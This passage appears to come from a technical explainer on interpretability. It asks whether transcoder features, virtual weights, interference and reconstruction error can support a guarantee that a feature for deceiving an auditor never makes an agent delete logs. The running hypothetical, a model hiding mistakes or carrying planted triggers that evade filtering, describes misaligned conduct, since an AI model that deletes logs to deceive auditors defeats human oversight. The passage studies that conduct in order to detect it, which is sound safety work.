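The example shows that the company needs an upper bound on d's activation. The highest activation found in a large dataset is not an upper bound, since another input might exceed it. However, most transformers normalise the residual stream before each MLP layer, which does give one.

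A common form of normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. If the vector has n entries, the result always has length √n, whatever the input was. The pre-activation of d is the dot product of its encoder vector e_d with this normalised vector, plus its bias. A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so

> z_d(x) ≤ ‖e_d‖ × √n + b_d for every x

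Models usually multiply each entry by a learned constant after dividing, but the analyst can fold those constants into e_d.

GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and √768 is about 27.7. If d has an encoder vector of length 0.2 and no bias, its activation can never exceed 0.2 × 27.7, or about 5.5. Then c receives at most 0.3 × 5.5, or about 1.7, from d. That is under c's threshold, so d can't fire c by itself on any input. With an encoder vector of length 0.3, d could reach 8.3 and c could receive 2.5, so the claim fails.

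The ceiling holds for every input, but it is loose. Feature d would reach it only if the residual stream pointed exactly along d's encoder vector, and perhaps no text makes it do so. To lower the ceiling, one would need to know which vectors the model can produce. The ceiling also depends on the transcoder reading the normalised vector. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so a feature that reads it before normalisation has no comparable limit.

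Normalisation also causes a problem, because virtual weights treat its divisor as a constant. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) fixes the divisors at their values for the prompt being traced, but they differ on other prompts. If the divisor before a layer falls to half its usual value, every weight into that layer in effect doubles. If this happens before both m and c, the weights in the example become 1.2 and 1, and d can fire c at an activation of only 2. A claim for all inputs therefore needs either a lower limit on the divisor or the assumption that it doesn't change.

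### The background

So far, only d and m have influenced c. In a real model, nearly every earlier feature does. Suppose there are 10,000 others, each with a weight to c between −0.01 and 0.01 and an activation of at most 5. Each can add at most 0.05, a fortieth of what c needs to fire.

In the worst case, all 10,000 are fully active and all their weights are positive. They add 10,000 × 0.05 = 500, which is 250 times the threshold. If at most 100 of them are active at once, the worst case is 5, still well above the threshold of 2. Real transcoders have many more features. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with an average of 235 active on each token. At 0.05 each, 235 features would add almost 12.

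In the typical case, if the 100 active features have weights with random signs, their contributions mostly cancel. Each contribution has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. If the contributions are independent, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of their number, so it is at most 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. The threshold of 2 is four standard deviations away, and a normally distributed total would exceed it on about one token in 30,000.

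Even that overstates the risk, because it gives every active feature the largest possible weight and activation. If both are spread evenly over their ranges, the standard deviation is about 0.17 and the background alone will practically never fire c. With d at 5, the input to c is already 1.5, and the background adds the remaining 0.5 about once in 700 tokens.

The worst-case figure of 500 is useless because almost any feature in any large model, harmless or not, would have a similar one. It is also impossible to reach, because normalisation fixes the length of the vector that the contributions add up to, and this limits c's pre-activation. If c's encoder vector has length 0.3 and its bias is zero, its pre-activation can't exceed 8.3. This tighter bound doesn't help either. c should fire when the agent has good reason to delete a log, for example when an administrator asks it to, so any correct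 upper bound on c must be above its threshold.

### Why sparsity in the data is no guarantee

The figure of 100 active features was observed on ordinary text. Training penalises feature activity on the training text, but nothing in a JumpReLU transcoder limits how many features can be active on an unusual input. A Top-k transcoder never keeps more than k features, so the worst case of 5 is a true upper bound if k is 100 and c receives input from a single layer. That bound is still above the threshold, and Top-k has the drawback that features compete with each other, as described earlier.

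Assuming random signs is also unsafe. In trained models, features that tend to occur together can be arranged so that their overlaps reinforce each other. Someone who wants c to fire will also look for inputs on which the signs agree.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how such an attack works. A network with features in superposition can learn negative biases that filter out the small false activations caused by overlap, but this works only while the total of those activations stays small. An attacker who slightly activates many overlapping features at once can push the total past the bias, and can then do the same at the next layer. Compressed sensing, the mathematics that explains why superposition is possible, guarantees recovery of the original features with high probability for random inputs, but not for inputs chosen by an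 attacker.

They tested this on small networks trained to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. For each input, they searched for the change that most damaged the network's output, limited to 10% of the average input length. Clean inputs activated a few features that overlapped little, while the altered inputs activated many overlapping features at once. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Training on both altered and clean inputs reduced superposition and cut the average overlap between features by about half.

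This is good evidence for the toy networks, where researchers can measure superposition and vary it. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis measured superposition only indirectly, finding that sparse autoencoders reconstructed attack-resistant versions of the network more accurately. Language models differ from both because an attacker chooses tokens and can't adjust a vector by an arbitrarily small amount. This makes the attack harder but doesn't provide a bound.

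### Bounding the difference that d makes

Since c fires on some legitimate inputs, the company can't show that it never fires. It can instead try to show that d can add only a limited amount, whatever the background. This is the bounded-influence claim, and in the small example one can work out the limit.

Suppose d's ceiling is 8.3 and d acts only through m. Then d adds at most 0.6 × 8.3, or about 5, to the pre-activation of m. Without d, m might have been just below its threshold of 1, so d can raise m's activation from 0 to 6. That adds up to 3 to the pre-activation of c, which might have been just below 2, so c's activation can rise from 0 to 5. If each unit of c adds 0.4 to the logit of the delete command, d can raise the log-odds of deletion by at most 2, on every input and with any background.

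This is the kind of result the company wants, and it follows from weights and thresholds alone. But it requires the other weights out of d to be exactly zero. Suppose d also has a tiny positive weight to each of the 10,000 background features, and each feature has a threshold of 1 and a weight of 0.01 to c. In the worst case, all of them are just below their thresholds, so a slight push from d switches them all on at about 1, and together they add 100 to c. This happens because JumpReLU turns a tiny push into a full activation. With plain ReLU, the effect would grow in proportion to the push, but if d's weight to each feature were 0.01 and d were at its ceiling, the features would still add about 8 to c, which is too much.

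Weights like these are hard to avoid. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that when two layers hold features in superposition, the weights between those features must overlap too, which creates connections that serve no purpose in the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* demonstrates such connections in a trained transformer. The pathway argument therefore depends on whether these connections can be set to zero. Olah and colleagues think they probably can be for alignment purposes, but don't claim to have established this.

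### One statement that does hold for every input

Some facts about features follow from the form of the pre-activation, whatever the values of the weights. Ameisen and colleagues derive one, the *parallelogram constraint*, from the way models add numbers. If a feature is active on the prompts that ask for the sums x+y and z+w, it must also be active on at least one of the prompts that ask for x+w and z+y.

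The proof takes three steps. Suppose a feature receives one contribution that depends only on the first number and another that depends only on the second. Its pre-activation is then h(x+y) = b + p(x) + q(y), so the four pre-activations satisfy

> h(x+y) + h(z+w) = h(x+w) + h(z+y)

because both sides contain the same terms. If both terms on the left are above the threshold θ, their sum is above 2θ. The two terms on the right then also add up to more than 2θ, so at least one of them must be above θ.

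So no feature can detect a sum in one step. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1+4 and 2+3, but it would then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which sum to 4 and 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which features like the 6 + 9 feature provide.

The same reasoning applies to permissions. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from the name of the person making a request and another from the name of the log's owner, and is supposed to be active when the two match. If it is active when Alice asks about Alice's log and when Bob asks about Bob's, it must also be active in at least one of the mismatched cases, where Alice asks about Bob's log or Bob asks about Alice's. We can therefore conclude that the feature isn't a reliable permission check without finding a prompt on which it fails.

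The identity can also show that a feature stays silent. For the 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99, the pre-activation of a one-step feature depends on 100 values for the first number and 100 for the second. An analyst can measure h on the 100 prompts whose second number is 0 and the 99 others whose first number is 0, and calculate the rest from

> h(x+y) = h(x+0) + h(0+y) − h(0+0)

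If the largest result is below the threshold, 199 runs are enough to show that the feature does not fire on any of the 10,000 prompts. Compact proofs are an attempt to do the same for whole models.

The constraint holds only if the feature receives the two contributions separately, with no intermediate feature that responds to both numbers. Attention patterns and normalisation divisors must be the same on all the prompts compared. The threshold must be the same too, which excludes Top-k transcoders. The constraint describes the replacement model, and applies to the original only if the two work in the same way. It covers every combination in a family of inputs with a fixed form, which is far fewer than all inputs.

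### The four assumptions

The pathway argument for d relies on four assumptions about the replacement model:

1. **Complete features.** Every concept the model represents has a feature that covers all its cases. If a separate feature for deceiving an auditor has absorbed some of d's cases, a limit on d says nothing about them.
2. **No reconstruction error.** The features reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, on every input. Otherwise the pre-activation of c has an extra term that depends on the input and has no virtual weight, so nothing in the calculation limits it.
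3. **Fixed attention.** Attention patterns, and the normalisation divisors with them, are the same on every input. Otherwise d could influence c by changing where the model attends, and the weights into m and c would vary from prompt to prompt.
4. **The same mechanism.** The original model computes its outputs by the steps that the replacement model uses, including on inputs unlike the training text. Otherwise the original could have a route from d to the delete command that the replacement model lacks.

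## Which connections between features matter, and can the rest be ignored?

The bound on d's influence held only because d had no connection to the 10,000 background features. In trained transcoders, nearly every pair of features in different layers has some virtual weight between them, and counting all of these weights makes the bound too large to be useful. The company could still make its argument work by showing that most of the weights are noise and leaving them out.

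### How superposition reaches the weights

Suppose five features share a two-dimensional space, with their decoder vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the next layer only has to copy each feature. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other four. But the copies read from the same two dimensions. If each copy's encoder vector points to the same corner as its feature, then each feature has a weight of 1 to its own copy, about 0.31 (cos 72°) to the copies of its two neighbours, and about −0.81 (cos 144°) to the other two.

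No choice of encoder vectors gets rid of all the extra weights. The 25 virtual weights form a 5 × 5 matrix that is the product of a 5 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 5 matrix, so its rank is at most 2, while the ideal matrix has rank 5. Olah and colleagues call this *weight superposition* and the unwanted connections *interference weights*. Better features wouldn't remove the interference, because even a perfect set would have to be connected through the same two-dimensional space.

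A bias can hide most of the error. If every copy has a bias of −0.31 and one feature is active at 1, its own copy is active at 0.69 and the others are inactive. But when both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at 1, that feature's copy receives 0.62 and activates at 0.31. If the two neighbours are rarely active together in the training text, this error adds little to the average loss. If they never are, it adds nothing, so training does not push against the weights that cause it.

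A large virtual weight can therefore connect two unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Olah and colleagues reproduced the effect with two sets of 100 features, where each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative.

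### Ranking connections by what they do on real text

One feature in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model makes the model name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features that are hard to interpret or have no clear relation to games. To clear these away, they multiplied each virtual weight by a number that measures how active the two features are together on a dataset. The simpler version is *expected residual attribution*, or ERA. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t, it is

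> ERA(s, t) = V_st × E[ z_s(x) × 1(z_t(x) > 0) ]

where E is the average over the tokens in the dataset, and 1(…) equals 1 on tokens where t is active and 0 elsewhere. ERA is the average amount that s adds to t through the residual stream, counting only the tokens where t is active. Since a feature's meaning is often less clear when it is weakly active, the second version gives more weight to tokens where t is strongly active. This is *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

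> TWERA(s, t) = V_st × E[ z_s(x) × z_t(x) ] / E[ z_t(x) ]

Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA filtered out many unrelated concepts. It kept the most sensible of the large virtual weights, including those to a feature for the sport Ultimate frisbee and to one that makes the model name a game.

To see what else TWERA does, suppose feature t has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, and three earlier features connect to it.

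| Earlier feature | Virtual weight to t | Average activation while t is active | TWERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

TWERA removes A, which has the largest weight but is never active with t. It also ranks C far above B, although C's weight is 40 times smaller than B's. Ameisen and colleagues likewise found many extremely small virtual weights with strong TWERA values in their model. The ranking therefore reflects the co-activation statistics as much as the weights, which is why Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider the method sensitive to the choice of dataset.

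Both measures also work badly for inhibition. In the previous section's example, d made c fire by switching off a caution feature through a weight of −0.8. Whenever d is active enough to do this, the caution feature is inactive, so the product of their activations is zero. If d is always that active when it fires, ERA and TWERA are zero, and a filter based on them would delete the link the pathway depends on. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filters based on co-occurrence will miss weights through which one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

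### Telling real weights from interference

To study interference where they knew the right answer, Olah and colleagues trained toy networks. The first squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

> h = W · x
>
> x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

Each feature is active on 2% of inputs. The virtual weights are the 10,000 entries of U = WᵀW. The network only has to copy its input, so it needs only the 100 diagonal entries, and the other 9,900 would be zero if it had enough hidden dimensions.

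The note gives two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the observed weight minus the ideal weight, which is the weight the network would have without the squeeze. A weight of 0.31 to a neighbour's copy in the pentagon is all interference because the ideal there is 0, and a weight of 0.8 where the ideal is 1 has interference of −0.2. In the second definition, a weight is interference if removing it alone leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it.

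When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of the toy network from different random starts, the real weights matched across the copies, but the interference weights were unrelated. One could try the same check on a real model by training it twice and keeping the connections that reappear. But the features would have to reappear too, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most features of a large transcoder have no strong match in a second run.

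In real models, size alone doesn't separate real weights from interference weights. The base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer transformer has real weights and apparent interference weights of similar size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network to imitate a random circuit, a harder task than copying. The circuit was y = ReLU(A·x + v) with 128 features, and the network had only 16 dimensions. The matrix A allowed connections only within 8 blocks of 16 features, and about one in ten of those was non-zero. Roughly 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights were therefore intended connections, and they overlapped in size with the interference weights. The demonstration is somewhat fragile, because Olah and colleagues didn't find settings that kept all the features they wanted once training had converged.

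Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, since the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues worry that interpretability may eventually need billions of features, which would mean around 10¹⁸ virtual weights. They therefore tested four measures that take less computation on the toy network: the size of the virtual weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The measures looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they preserved than by how many real weights they found.

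In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the second toy network, but had to hold the compressing matrix fixed during training to get the same behaviour. They then learned an ordering of the weights directly, by training a mask that keeps the top k weights, with k varying at random. This ordering did far better than the four measures that take little compute. They also noted that removing weights one at a time ignores how weights act together.

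Testing links one at a time can mislead a safety analysis. Suppose the delete command starts with log-odds of −2, and two links each add 10. With both links, deletion is practically certain. Removing either one leaves log-odds of 8, or a probability of 99.97%, so each link looks unimportant by itself. Removing both lowers the probability to 12%.

Another approach splits the trained weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components contributing on each input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that one such method recovers the true mechanisms in toy settings, but leaves open whether the approach can separate interference from intended connections. Olah and colleagues doubt the approach's assumption that mechanisms add up in the weights. For example, if two features that should both be doubled point in opposite directions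 along one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the two mechanisms would give a weight of 4.

### A count in a one-layer language model

Toy networks can show that interference is possible, but not how much of it a language model contains. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer, then computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits. The model has no normalisation, which keeps these weights the same on every input.

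This expanded the 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights. The connections between tokens or positions and logits alone take 5,120 × 4,096 numbers, or about 21 million, whereas in the original model they share the same 256 dimensions. Much of the rest comes from the four attention heads, because each has its own tables. The expanded model reproduces the original exactly if one adds back the transcoder's error term.

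Turner and colleagues scored each weight in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate the divergence between the output with the weight and the output without it. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of some token, the estimate is

> effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[ s² × p × (1 − p) ]

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives the token. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse, and weights that are ineffective or harmful count as interference.

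Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "E" follows "IN". The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to a logit promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. This weight can have little effect if other parts of the model suppress "utions". To illustrate with invented numbers, if the weight to "utions" is 3 and the weight to "E" is 2, but the rest of the model leaves "utions" with a probability of 0.0001 and "E" with 0.3, then the effectiveness of the "utions" weight is ½ × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.00045. The effectiveness of the "E" weight is ½ × 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, about 900 times as large. In the real model, the "utions" weight was about three orders of magnitude less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

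The weight is also harmful. "utions" is never the correct next token after "IN", so any probability it gains is taken from other tokens, including the correct one. With the invented numbers, removing the weight would lower the loss by about 0.0001, which is too small a difference for training to have eliminated the weight.

Raw weights can be misleading in other cases too. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, but those weights are ineffective or harmful. Another feature activates on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but these barely matter because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The useful weights are those from the line break itself and from other whitespace tokens. The weights from other whitespace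 tokens are strongly negative, so the feature needs much more input from attention to activate on them than on a line break. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, though, the largest raw weights were among the helpful ones.

Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly all helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, effectiveness doesn't separate the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

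Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. For comparison, training had lowered the loss by 4.94 nats from the level of random guessing. Removing 99%, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has, badly damaged the predictions.

Measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million weights would have taken too much compute, so they measured a random sample of 7,765 over a billion tokens. In the sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average. The table shows how many weights different standards would require keeping, compared with the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

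| Standard | Share of virtual weights to keep | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss rises by about 0.01 nats (by effectiveness) | 30% | 99 million |
| Loss rises by about 0.07 nats (by effectiveness) | 15% | 50 million |
| 90% of all helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million |
| 99% of all helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| Every weight that helps on average | 47.6% | 158 million |

The 90% figure is encouraging but uncertain. It rests on fewer than 200 weights in the sample, and adding up the helpfulness of individual weights ignores the effects of removing many at once. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when described using these tokens and features. They suspect that a better way of scoring weights would not change this much, and that progress requires different units. For example, units for languages or parts of speech might replace thousands of connections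 between single tokens.

This result comes from a very small model and a transcoder in which some features still have several meanings, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. But removing interference is not enough to make a global circuit readable, since removing the least effective 85% of the weights still left about 17 times as many as in the original model.

### Keeping every weight or filtering them

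If the company kept every weight, it would have too many for anyone to read. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has about 47 trillion direct virtual weights between features in different layers, if its features are spread evenly across layers. A computer could process them, but the upper bounds it computed would be as useless as the worst-case sums in the previous section.

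If it filters the weights instead, its conclusion depends on the data used for filtering. Suppose the dataset contains no text in which an agent deletes a log to hide something, which is the event the company is worried about. Features d and c are then never active together, so ERA and TWERA for the link between them are zero no matter how large the virtual weight is. The filtered graph would show no direct link from d to the delete command. If c is never active in the dataset, ERA is zero for every link into it, and TWERA is undefined (zero divided by zero).

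Effectiveness avoids some of these problems. For links to features, Turner and colleagues recalculate the later feature's activation without the weight, so they can detect a link that switches a feature off. But effectiveness is still an average over text, so a weight that matters only on rare tokens can score very low. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the log-odds of deletion on a token, raising the probability of deletion from 12% to 50%. Its effectiveness on that token is ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. If such a token comes up once in a billion, the average is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the tiny model, the cut-off for removing 85% of the weights was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so this weight would have been removed. Its effect would probably not have been measured at all, since Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness over about 537 million tokens, and a sample of that size is more likely than not to miss a one-in-a-billion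 token.

Averages can still support a claim about the distribution they come from. Suppose the company has discarded a set of links with positive weights to c, and measures how much these links add to c on each token, including tokens where c is inactive. If they add 0.001 on average, they can add more than 0.5 on at most one token in 500, since otherwise the average would be higher. Like a result from behavioural testing, this bound fails if the rare tokens become common.

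Adding unusual and hostile prompts to the dataset would improve the filter, but the claim would then cover only prompts like those in the dataset. The company would still have to guess what kind of input might use a discarded link. Training the model or its transcoder to have fewer links is another option, but the sparser version might work differently from the original.

### Does alignment need the interference weights?

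Olah and colleagues suggest that whether interference weights matter for safety depends on the goal. They think work on alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, can quite likely ignore them. They would prefer a method that separates real weights from interference, so that researchers could bring the interference back when it is relevant.

There is a good argument for this view. If training has taught a model to deceive, the connections involved must have lowered the training loss, so they count as real weights under the second definition. Interference weights are side effects of compression. One of them may happen to connect d to the delete command, but a long deceptive plan would need many connections to work together, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

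The argument depends on scoring the weights on the right data. During reinforcement learning on agent tasks, a model may learn to hide mistakes, and the connections involved may do nothing useful on ordinary web text. Scored on web text, they would look like interference. The connections behind a planted trigger that appears in a handful of training documents would also look like interference, because they lower the loss a great deal on those documents but hardly at all on average.

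A weight that helps on the training data can also stop helping on other inputs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap strengthens the signal. When the features occur in other combinations, the same overlap fits the signal less well, so whether it helps or interferes depends partly on the inputs.

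The argument is also weaker for simple harms than for complicated plans. Deleting a log takes one command, and a single accidental connection could make that command more likely. Olah and colleagues say the claim needs serious scrutiny and that they are not fully convinced of it. They offer a weaker version, in which interference weights matter for alignment but much less than real ones. They think this may be the pivotal question in whether global analysis of models is possible.

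If the company accepted their view, it could claim that training has not built a pathway from d to the delete command, which would be useful to know, but not that no input makes d trigger the command. An input might still do so through the interference weights the company had set aside.

### Interference as a way in for attackers

How much the interference weights matter on unusual inputs is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Gorton and Lewis found a link between superposition and vulnerability to such inputs in toy networks, with one marked exception. Vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Each feature in a pair can only push the other's activation down, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the interference does little harm. The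 sign and arrangement of the overlaps therefore matter as well as their number.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced part of this result in the same kind of toy network. Over the range of sparsity tested, networks trained on attacked inputs represented fewer features, and those they dropped tended to have the most harmful overlaps. In a second experiment, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The set-up nearly guaranteed this second result, because the attacks were several times larger than the biggest signal a weak feature could produce. Still, it suggests that a network can become more robust by giving up information, which would be a significant drawback of training interference away.

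*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the data affect how a network arranges its features, that this arrangement determines which features interfere, and that the interference determines which adversarial changes to an input succeed. This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another trained on similar data. The paper examined this account in theory and tested it on image classifiers, and concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

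There is also evidence against a simple link. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many features a network represents from how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's features. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. The researchers also trained several kinds of image classifier on attacked inputs. When the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, it became more robust and represented more features. When the task was hard or the network was small, the number of features fell, as Gorton and Lewis would predict.

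This is evidence against the idea that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples and that robustness always requires less of it. It is weaker evidence against the narrower idea that attackers can exploit interference, because Bereska and colleagues counted features without measuring how their directions overlap. A network could hold more features while arranging them more safely, as the exception for opposite pairs suggests. The dilemma over filtering depends only on the narrower idea. If some inputs can make discarded connections matter, a claim about all inputs has to account for those connections.

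The attacks in these experiments were all on toy networks and image classifiers. Turner and colleagues found interference in a language model, but they measured it on ordinary text, where the "utions" weight is harmless because the rest of the model reliably outweighs it. It is still an open question whether someone could choose a string of tokens on which the rest of a model fails to outweigh such a weight, and whether they could do the same for a link from d to the delete command.

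## What do reconstruction errors leave outside the claim?

Suppose the company could settle which virtual weights matter. Those weights would still describe only the part of the model that the transcoders reproduce. The rest of an MLP layer's output is the error term, which for an input x is

> r(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Later layers of the real model read all of MLP(x), including r(x), so the error can make a feature fire without any virtual weight to account for it.

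In the toy example from the first section, the Polish-surname feature's activation must exceed 1.2 to switch on the layer-6 feature, whose encoder vector is (0.5, 1, −1). On the doubtful surname it is only 0.4, so the transcoder outputs (0.4, 0.8, 0) and the layer-6 feature's pre-activation is −2. Suppose the real MLP layer outputs (0.4, 2.8, −0.5). The reconstruction error is then (0, 2, −0.5), and its dot product with the encoder vector is 2.5. This raises the pre-activation to 0.5, so the layer-6 feature fires even though the surname feature's activation is only a third of the threshold calculated from the weights.

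### Error nodes

An attribution graph represents the error as a node. Researchers run the original model on the prompt, subtract each transcoder's output from the real MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant. In the example, the graph would have an edge of 1 from the surname feature and an edge of 2.5 from an error node. The *local replacement model*, which adds back every error and freezes attention patterns and normalisation divisors, has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt.

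Error nodes have edges leading out but none leading in, so anyone tracing a path back from the output has to stop on reaching one. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". Error nodes also have no readable meaning, because an error vector mixes everything the transcoder missed at that token.

With this repair, the local replacement model behaves like the original only on the input that supplied the errors, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out. A graph made of weights alone can't include error nodes, because an error vector changes direction from prompt to prompt, whereas a feature's decoder vector is fixed and only its activation varies. If the error is (0, 2, −0.5) on the doubtful surname and (0, 1, −1) on a clear one, no single set of outgoing weights fits both.

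In principle, the weights determine the error, because r(x) is the difference between two functions with fixed parameters. But analysing r(x) means analysing the MLP's neurons, which transcoders were invented to avoid.

### How large the errors are

Ameisen and colleagues report the following averages for their largest CLTs.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
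| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Length of error relative to output, if the percentage is a share of squared length | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The percentages are probably shares of a squared quantity, since the training loss is squared error, which is commonly divided by the variance of the outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, treat normalised squared error and the fraction of variance left unexplained as the same thing. An error of 11.5% would then mean that the error vector is about a third as long as what it is compared with (√0.115 ≈ 0.34).

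The relative size of an error also depends on what it is compared with. Explained variance compares the error with the output's deviation from its average, which may be much shorter than the output itself. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports both measures for the sparse layers that replace a chess model's attention and MLP layers. Every replacement explains more than 60% of the variance, and its error is on average less than 0.3 times as long as the output. A layer that left 40% of the variance unexplained would have an error about 0.63 times as long as the typical deviation from the average. That error could still be less than 0.3 times as long as the output if most of the output were the same on every token. The last row of the table is therefore an upper estimate if the percentages are shares of variance.

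Small errors add up when the replacement model runs without corrections, because each transcoder receives inputs altered by earlier errors but was trained only on the original model's activations. In this setting, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original's next token about half the time. The test was hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues still give the figure of about 50% in their 2026 survey.

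Newer work reports much higher agreement in narrower tests. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, replacement models for four sizes of Qwen-3 chose the same token as the original on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts. Each size was tested on 150 prompts, so the highest and lowest scores differ by two prompts. Every prompt asked the model to store, update or read back a memory and ended with a fixed opening for the answer, which leaves few plausible next tokens. The result shows that transcoders can be accurate on one family of prompts, but it is weak evidence about their accuracy on text in general.

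In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that accuracy stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image.

Reconstructing each layer well doesn't guarantee a good replacement for the whole model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with sparse versions of the model's own MLP layers. The transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two sparse versions, but their next-token probabilities differed from the original model's substantially more than those of any neuron-based version. Part of this gap may come from training, since the researchers trained the corrections to the neuron-based versions partly to match the original's output probabilities.

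### How much of a graph the features explain

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much error nodes matter in a graph. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. The stricter *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Both scores ignore whether an influence is positive or negative.

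The prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", shows the difference:

| Graph built with | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but errors accumulate along a path. If every node receives 80% of its input from features or tokens, then over three links only 0.8³, or 51%, of the input traces back to the tokens. CLTs have shorter paths, so they lose less. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 links with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table.

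These scores are for a single prompt. Averaged over a larger set, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders gave the biggest improvement, and adding features gave large but diminishing returns. Even with cross-layer transcoders, 39% of the influence in the "telephone" graph starts at error nodes, though the prompt is an ordinary sentence.

### What an error can do to a feature

The error changes a later feature's pre-activation by the dot product of the feature's encoder vector e and r(x), which is at most the product of their lengths:

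> |e · r(x)| ≤ ‖e‖ × ‖r(x)‖

Feature c, which raises the logit of the delete command, has a threshold of 2 and an encoder vector of length 0.3. Suppose that each MLP layer's output has length 6, measured on the scale of the normalised residual stream that c reads, and that its reconstruction error is a third as long (length 2). One layer's error can then shift c's pre-activation by at most 0.6, but the errors of ten earlier layers can together shift it by up to 6, three times the threshold.

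Reconstruction errors can matter because their directions aren't random. If the transcoder has no feature for deceiving an auditor, its error on text about that will tend to point in the direction the model uses for the concept, and c will read that direction if the delete command depends on the concept. Errors in random directions would hardly matter. In a space of 768 dimensions, the typical shift from one layer would be 0.6 / √768, or about 0.02, and the typical total from ten layers would be about 0.07.

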